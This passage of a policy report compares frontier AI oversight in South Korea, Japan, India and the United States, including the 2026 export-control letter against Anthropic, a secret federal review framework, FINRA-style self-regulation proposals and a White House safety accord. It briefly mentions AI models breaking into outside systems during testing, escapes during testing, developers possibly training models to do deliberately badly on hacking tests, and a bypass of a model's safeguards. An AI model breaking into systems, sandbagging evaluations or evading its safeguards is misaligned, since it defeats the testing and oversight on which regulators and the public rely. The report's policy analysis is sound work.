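The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative when the Act requires one, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. That is far too little to outweigh what a frontier developer gains from an early release. The EU's maximum fine for a model developer is at least €15 million, several hundred times the Korean maximum.

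The ministry has suspended even these fines until at least January 2027. Until then, it investigates only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Instead, it has published guidelines and run a help desk. By September the desk had received 461 online questions, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

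The government's other steps in 2026 were mostly promotional or advisory. Amendments in force since July favour AI products in public purchasing and widen support for people who have trouble accessing AI (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). The government announced national ethics principles in August, but experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) said the principles had no legal force. The ministry also set up a reform group with members from law, industry and civil society, which prepared changes to the Act itself. The group's draft clarifies confusing terms but keeps the principle of minimum regulation and maximum promotion, according to a December report, *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* (박, 2026).

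### Complaints from both sides

Companies complain mainly that the Act is vague. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank, criticised its broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". Start-ups also feared that a single investigation could ruin them, and the ministry said in response that it might soften its power to investigate by decree (The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*). The grace period was another concession, but the main employers' federation asked in December 2026 for a longer one, arguing that the ministry had still not settled important details. *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* (김시소, 2026) also cites a January survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing. The government had not yet decided whether to extend the period.

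Other critics think the Act requires too little. Civil society groups pressed for stronger safety measures while lawmakers were drafting it, according to the legal publisher Chambers. In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the country lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating people when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The reform group answered that AI services had caused no particular problems so far and that global competition was fierce. That is a reasonable defence of light rules for labels and paperwork, but a much weaker one for rare, severe harms, because one would expect a quiet first year even if the risk were serious.

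One of nine amendment bills introduced between late June and early August would go further by letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and predicts that privacy law will provide the real oversight. Some evidence supports this forecast. In February 2025, weeks after its chatbot became popular, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea on the advice of the country's independent privacy commission. But privacy law is of little use against a model whose dangers don't involve personal data.

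### Japan's headquarters and its plan

The Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The law that parliament passed in May 2025 did not follow that preference. Its English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has only 28 main articles, ten of them about the AI Strategic Headquarters. According to the government's outline, also from Japanese Law Translation, the reasons for the law are that Japan lags behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens are worried about the technology.

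The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. This gives every ministry a say, but such a large and busy group must leave most of the work to officials in the Cabinet Office. The headquarters prepares a basic plan for AI, and the cabinet adopts it. The first plan, from December 2025, sets the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It also commits the government to reducing risks and adjusting policy quickly as the technology changes.

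Companies that develop or use AI in their business have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. The government is to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can then guide or advise the companies involved. The Act does not punish a company that withholds information or ignores the advice.

### Publicity and existing law

Japan relies on publicity to give this advice some force. If a company's AI seriously violates people's rights, officials can publish what they found and, in a bad enough case, name the company. Japanese firms also have a long habit of following "administrative guidance", ministries' informal requests to the industries they oversee. Guidance is voluntary, and Japanese law forbids officials to retaliate against a company that declines it. Naming should work best on a company with a reputation to protect in Japan, and is a weaker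 threat to an anonymous app maker or a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

An early example came in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after people used Grok, the xAI chatbot that runs on X, to make sexualised images of real people. The responsible minister said the government would consider every option if nothing changed. X tightened the image tools that month, but Britain's online safety regulator had also opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so it is hard to tell whether the Japanese request made any difference.

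Existing law covers much of the rest. In Japan, making malware to attack other people's computers is a crime whether or not an AI model wrote the code. Privacy and copyright law apply to AI companies as they do to others. These laws work fairly well when the wrongdoer can be identified and the harm can be repaired. But criminal law mostly punishes the attacker afterwards and gives the model's developer little reason to test more carefully before release.

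Companies have had little reason to object to a law without penalties. Critics can say that the least cooperative developer can ignore it. The government can reply that it can still change its approach, but passing a new law takes time, and a model published in the meantime may be impossible to withdraw.

### Can a ministry that promotes AI also police it?

The conflict is clearest in South Korea because its science ministry has powers to punish, though modest ones. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version (KLRI, 2026), the Act has 17 articles on developing AI and its industry and ten on ethics and trust. The committee and the ministry jointly published the government's AI plan for 2026–2028, which aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministry also supports the development of Korean models, so it may one day have to investigate a model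 it helped fund.

Personal ties add to the problem, as they do in Poland. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to head LG's AI research institute, and the committee's full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, led AI research at the internet company Naver. Both companies build their own large models. The two men's experience is valuable in a field with so few experts, and nothing suggests that either has favoured his former employer. Still, a decision not to act against one of those companies would be easier to trust if an independent regulator made it.

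Japan has seen what can go wrong when one ministry both promotes and regulates an industry. Until 2012, the industry ministry promoted nuclear power and also housed the agency that inspected nuclear plants. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The government then set up a separate nuclear regulator. AI differs from nuclear power in many ways, but in both cases officials whose success depends on the industry's growth have a reason to doubt bad news about it.

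Supporters of a ministry can argue that it knows the technology and already has the industry's attention. A minister must also answer to parliament and the public for failures, while the head of an independent agency may be harder to hold to account. These are good arguments for letting a ministry write guidance and fund safety research, but they are much less convincing when officials must decide whether to stop a popular Korean product. The ministry could ease doubts about its impartiality by ending the grace period on time and treating Korean and foreign developers alike. Extending the grace period would not prove that industry had captured the ministry, since the rules are unclear, but the ministry is responsible for clarifying them.

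### Selling the hacking model in Seoul and Tokyo

The Californian developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws could launch it in both countries within its month. In South Korea, the developer would need to appoint a local representative if, for example, its worldwide revenue the year before was at least 1 trillion won. It would also have to tell users there that they were dealing with AI and label the model's output.

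Whether the science minister would learn about the hacking ability depends largely on the three conditions for very large models. If training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have no duty to report. Above that figure, the developer might still argue that the ability to find software flaws threatens computers rather than fundamental rights. The ministry could answer that an attack on a hospital threatens both. Even if the developer accepted the duty, the minister could only read its report and order a correction if the developer broke the rules. The high-impact rules would probably not apply unless someone built the model into a system such as a power company's controls.

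Japan's Act is likely to cover the developer too. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that discussions in parliament indicated that the Act applies to foreign companies. The developer would not have to file anything or pass a test. Officials could ask what its own tests had found and advise it to sell the full version only to vetted security firms. A developer hoping for Japanese banks as customers would probably cooperate. Its rival, a few weeks behind, could refuse and risk only bad publicity.

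### India's guidelines

India has chosen to coordinate AI oversight without a general AI law. In November 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute for testing and research. The guidelines leave enforcement to existing regulators under existing laws, such as those on information technology, personal data and consumer protection. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents, which could show where those laws fall short. The same ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power and Indian models. India therefore also has the conflict between promotion and oversight, though the guidelines give the ministry no new power to punish developers.

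## The United States: government review of models without a licensing law

No federal law requires a developer to show the US government a model before releasing it. Yet on 12 June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at officials' request. In about three months, the government had assembled a review system from voluntary agreements, an executive order and export-control law, and it has refused to publish the system's rules.

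### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it cannot order a developer to do anything. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

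The new agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may supply CAISI with model versions that have reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one if someone bypasses its safeguards.

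CAISI is small for this job. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counted more than 40 evaluations by a staff of roughly 30. CAISI has received about $30 million since 2024, and Rasser estimates that it spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart.

The center has also become less open. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

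### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's April disclosure of Claude Mythos's hacking ability pushed the White House towards some kind of review. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

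Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

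The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to those partners, so a public launch could come even later. The definition depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law ten days later.

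Before that happened, critics had faulted the order for opposing reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

### How the export-control letter worked

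On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours.

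The legal tool was an "is informed" letter. Export rules usually list controlled goods in public, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can also write privately to one company to say that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The duty starts at once, with no public draft or consultation. The department had never used such a letter so broadly, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department had used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

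Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so they could affect an Indian engineer working on a visa in San Francisco.

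The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's position hard to reconcile with a 2016 rule, under which potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The department could reply that a foreign rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

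Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think BIS lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible", but noted that remote use may not count as an export.

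No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future challenger would have a hard time because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. A company would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution.

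### What the government thought was wrong with Fable

The letter did not explain the danger. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Rozenshtein gives two accounts of what followed. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that officials already knew about and that other public models shared.

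It is unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's finding. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also builds competing models. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick who had tested the models, whether rival models could do the same things, and what would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

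Lutnick lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June he let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic committed to working with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, which let Anthropic resume general sales of Fable (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

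### Why OpenAI agreed to wait

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that Anthropic's treatment served as an implicit threat to every other developer. That seems likely. A developer that refuses an official request now knows that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign users within hours, and in practice perhaps all its users. The threat can work without the department sending another letter. But OpenAI's motives are not documented, and it may have been willing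 to cooperate anyway. It described the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

A threat like this could act as the penalty that makes testing the better choice in the race between developers A and B, but only if each developer expects the same treatment as its rival. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A developer might conclude that good relations with officials protect it better than careful testing does.

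### The August framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework.

Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One source said that the government had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit nearly finished models for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. During that time, the government keeps the model in a secure environment, and the developer's employees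 may have only limited access to it. If so, the framework, unlike China's filing rules, restricts internal use of an unreleased model.

The published order and the reporting together give this division of work:

| Body | Known role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the classified tests and design the framework |
| CAISI | Tests models under its own agreements with developers |
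| Commerce Department | Advises on the framework and can require export licences |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises on the tests and the framework |

The United States therefore has no central AI authority, and the security agencies have more formal influence over the review than the civilian body with testing agreements. The order does not name anyone to decide whether a tested model may go on sale, presumably because it gives nobody that power. In June the commerce secretary made the decision about Anthropic, but it is unclear who approved GPT-5.6.

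### The attempt to get the framework published

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for records of the framework, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the group received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The framework's text stayed secret despite an accord at the White House that month. At the end of October the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office withheld all 30 of its records, citing national security, according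 to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

This leaves several basic questions open:

- Which models are covered? The NSA's threshold is classified, and even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model.
- What must a model do to pass? Nobody has published the result that would lead officials to ask for a delay.
- Can a developer appeal? The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. The framework may contain an internal appeal, but there is no public sign of one.
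- How are small developers treated? Only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees the secrecy itself as a benefit to large companies.
- Can a developer still show its model to other governments? Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, raised this in October. Britain's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, so at least some of this sharing has continued.

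Secrecy also makes the framework worse at coordinating competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers hold back more readily when they can see their rivals doing the same. Under this framework, a developer may know how long officials kept its own model, but not whether they examined a rival's as closely.

### Is this licensing?

The June letter imposed a licensing requirement, at least for foreign users, because Anthropic risked prosecution if it served them without a licence. OpenAI could lawfully have refused in the case of GPT-5.6, so that launch did not involve licensing, though how free OpenAI's choice was is disputed.

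Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The administration sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public gets it. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* had already described the order as mandatory licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street, quoted by Nolan, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules.

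These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they all object to the method. Congress passed no law for this purpose, the public had no chance to comment on the rules, and courts have had little opportunity to review them. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model but not the other, or holding back a model to help a company in which the president's family has invested. Those cases are hypothetical, but the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. This doesn't prove that the letter was retaliation, and the bypass may have been serious, but a published finding would have made it much easier to tell.

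Rasser argues that the present system is already open to regulatory capture, since a competitor's private message to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown in June and there is no public record of an independent check.

The best argument for the administration is speed. By Rasser's account, officials sent the letter about 24 hours after hearing about the bypass. A public consultation lasting several months would be useless if a model on sale could help thousands of people break into hospitals. Legislatures are slower still, as Britain's long-delayed AI bill shows. Discretion also let officials ease the restriction after two weeks and end it after 18 days. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that a legitimate security concern may have prompted the letter, though the response may also have been disproportionate. Conner concedes that a government may need to restrict a dangerous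 model, and wants Congress to provide that power with safeguards. The White House calls the June order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Fast action can still do harm, especially with such an imprecise tool. The shutdown also took Fable away from people who used it to defend computer systems. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders would ask". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors.

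The argument for speed supports an emergency power better than it supports secret rules. Keeping the hacking tests classified makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, or deliberately badly, but that reason does not apply to deadlines, appeals or the treatment of small companies. Rasser wants Congress to combine speed with accountability through a 72-hour emergency review followed by a written decision within 30 days.

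"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. It is harder to say whether the term describes the system in December, because the government does not appear to publish which models it has reviewed under the framework or whether it has delayed any.

### The imaginary release in the United States

Suppose the Californian developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws wants to launch it at home in a month.

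1. If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, it can let CAISI test the model with its safeguards off. (Documented.)
2. It can ask whether the model is covered, and the NSA's threshold settles the answer. (Documented.) A model this good at hacking would probably be over the threshold. (Inferred, because the threshold is classified.)
3. The government can have access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. (Documented.) If officials use all 30, the developer will probably miss its public launch date. (Inferred.)
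4. Officials may ask it to start with a small group of partners, such as banks and power companies that need to repair their systems. (Documented for GPT-5.6, inferred for this model.)
5. If the developer refuses and launches anyway, the Commerce Department could send it an export-control letter. (Documented once, against Anthropic. That the department would do it again is an inference.)
6. The developer could sue, but it might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled. (Inferred from the Legion case, which ended without a ruling.)

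The rival a few weeks behind might face the same review, a lighter one or none. If it published its model's weights, the framework would apparently not cover the model. The Commerce Department might also find it harder to use an export-control letter, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

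## The White House accord and proposals for an industry self-regulator

While federal officials were preparing their unpublished review framework, developers and the White House were considering whether the AI industry could do much of the oversight itself. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, but nobody has set one up yet. In September, leaders of six companies promised President Trump that they would monitor their own models and hire outside auditors.

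### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but few brokerage firms can choose not to join. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one that covers the whole business. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based partly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading.

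FINRA writes rules on how brokers must treat customers, and its examiners inspect firms periodically, the riskier ones more often. It can fine or expel a firm, or bar a broker from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false or misleading information.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court.

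In the race between developers A and B, a self-regulator like FINRA could deter cutting corners much as a government penalty would. A broker that cuts corners risks a fine, and one that leaves FINRA to avoid the rules loses most of its business. If membership were voluntary, the least careful firm could leave.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published his plan for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Making it mandatory would be close to licensing and would almost certainly need a new law.

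Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The idea was still under consideration in October, when Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

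The proposal is attractive in large part because engineers could revise the tests as models improve, without waiting for a federal agency to change its rules. A government body would still have the final say over serious decisions. Google and its largest rivals would also have the advantage of helping to design the body that judges them.

### Who pays the examiner?

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could work but name five unsolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Of these, the financial industry's experience is most instructive on independence.

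They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond sellers, who pay agencies such as Moody's to rate their bonds. An agency that rates harshly may lose the next job to a more generous competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to huge numbers of securities built from risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

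The industry also funds FINRA, but a broker can't withhold its fees after a bad inspection or hire a more lenient examiner. Industry funding therefore seems less dangerous than letting each company choose who checks it. FINRA's board is a more likely weak point. Public members must outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that the public members can develop their own conflicts of interest.

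They would go further than FINRA and separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, provided someone supplied the outside money.

Independence alone does not make a regulator effective. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that between 2003 and 2005 staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud but had not investigated properly, partly because they doubted that the investments came under FINRA's authority. The SEC, a public agency, had suspected Stanford since 1997 and was no quicker to stop him. An AI body limited to models awaiting release could similarly fail to investigate incidents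 during testing, such as those in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems.

### Access, secrets and measurement

FINRA can demand a member's records and bar people who refuse to hand them over, while AI evaluators mostly have to negotiate access with the developer for each release and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that combine funding with access, including to models a company uses only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. They also want scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, with conflict-of-interest rules to stop the job from becoming a route to employment at a frontier developer. FINRA can recruit from a large supply of accountants, lawyers and former brokers, but an AI body would have to compete with the companies it tests for a much smaller group of candidates.

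Finance offers little guidance on national security. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. They propose that a small group of intelligence officials with security clearance advise on the tests but not write them. The public would see ratings, each developer would get its own detailed findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

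To be seen as legitimate, however, the body may need a broader membership and mandate. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are unlikely to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues would give these governments and public-interest groups seats on the board. But a board with foreign members probably could not discuss everything that American intelligence agencies want to keep secret. The American public might also distrust a body that tests for cyberattacks and ignores jobs or privacy. A wider mandate could improve trust, though it would give a new organisation more work before it had learned to do its original job well.

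Measurement is the hardest problem. A FINRA examiner can check a broker's accounts against its bank records, but nobody has a comparably settled way to show that a frontier model is safe. Credit rating agencies had conflicts of interest, but they also had a measurement problem. Their models badly underestimated how many home loans would fail at the same time, so an independent agency using the same models might also have got the ratings wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on a single test result, and stating that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Such a certificate would reflect the uncertainty better, but it would be less useful to an official who must quickly decide whether a model can go on sale.

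### How Washington took more control over exchanges

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) uses the history of securities regulation to argue against one large self-regulator. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges mostly in charge of themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun that the government kept behind the door and hoped never to use. The Maloney Act then extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

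In 1975, after experience had exposed gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the exchanges' rules, review their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly. Frazier accepts that some of this was justified, because a private organisation that can shut a firm out of its industry needs public supervision. But he objects that supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

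The courts may also limit what a private AI body could do without a federal agency. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, but blocking a frontier model could cost a developer far more than expulsion costs a small broker. A private AI body might therefore be able to test a model and recommend a delay, but a federal agency would have to order the delay.

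Frazier would create several specialised bodies. One for cyber risks would answer to the cyber defence agency CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum tests. Only government could impose penalties. Each supervising agency would know its subject, but a general-purpose model could need approval from two or three bodies, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk of losing control of a model. Frazier also wants evaluators to compete, but admits that developers might look for the most lenient one, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies.

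The growth of federal control can also count in favour of the securities model. The industry started with rules it knew how to run, and Congress took more control when it was disappointed with the results. But the main correction came 41 years after the original law. An AI self-regulator would need much earlier reviews, preferably on dates set in the law that creates it.

### The accord of 29 September

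The document the companies signed is much simpler than any of these designs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, with one page for signatures. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

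Under the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
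2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

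Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg had reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's President Xi and then drafted it.

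Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no announced means of enforcing the accord. Trump left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, although the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit would therefore run some legal risk, even though the accord is voluntary.

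The signatories and their supporters disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described it as a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as having achieved its goal. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation but saw unanswered questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

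### What the four layers could catch

One clear strength of the accord is that it covers training as well as deployment. China's filing rules exempt models that a company keeps to itself, and lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers escapes during testing. An auditor under the accord could examine both.

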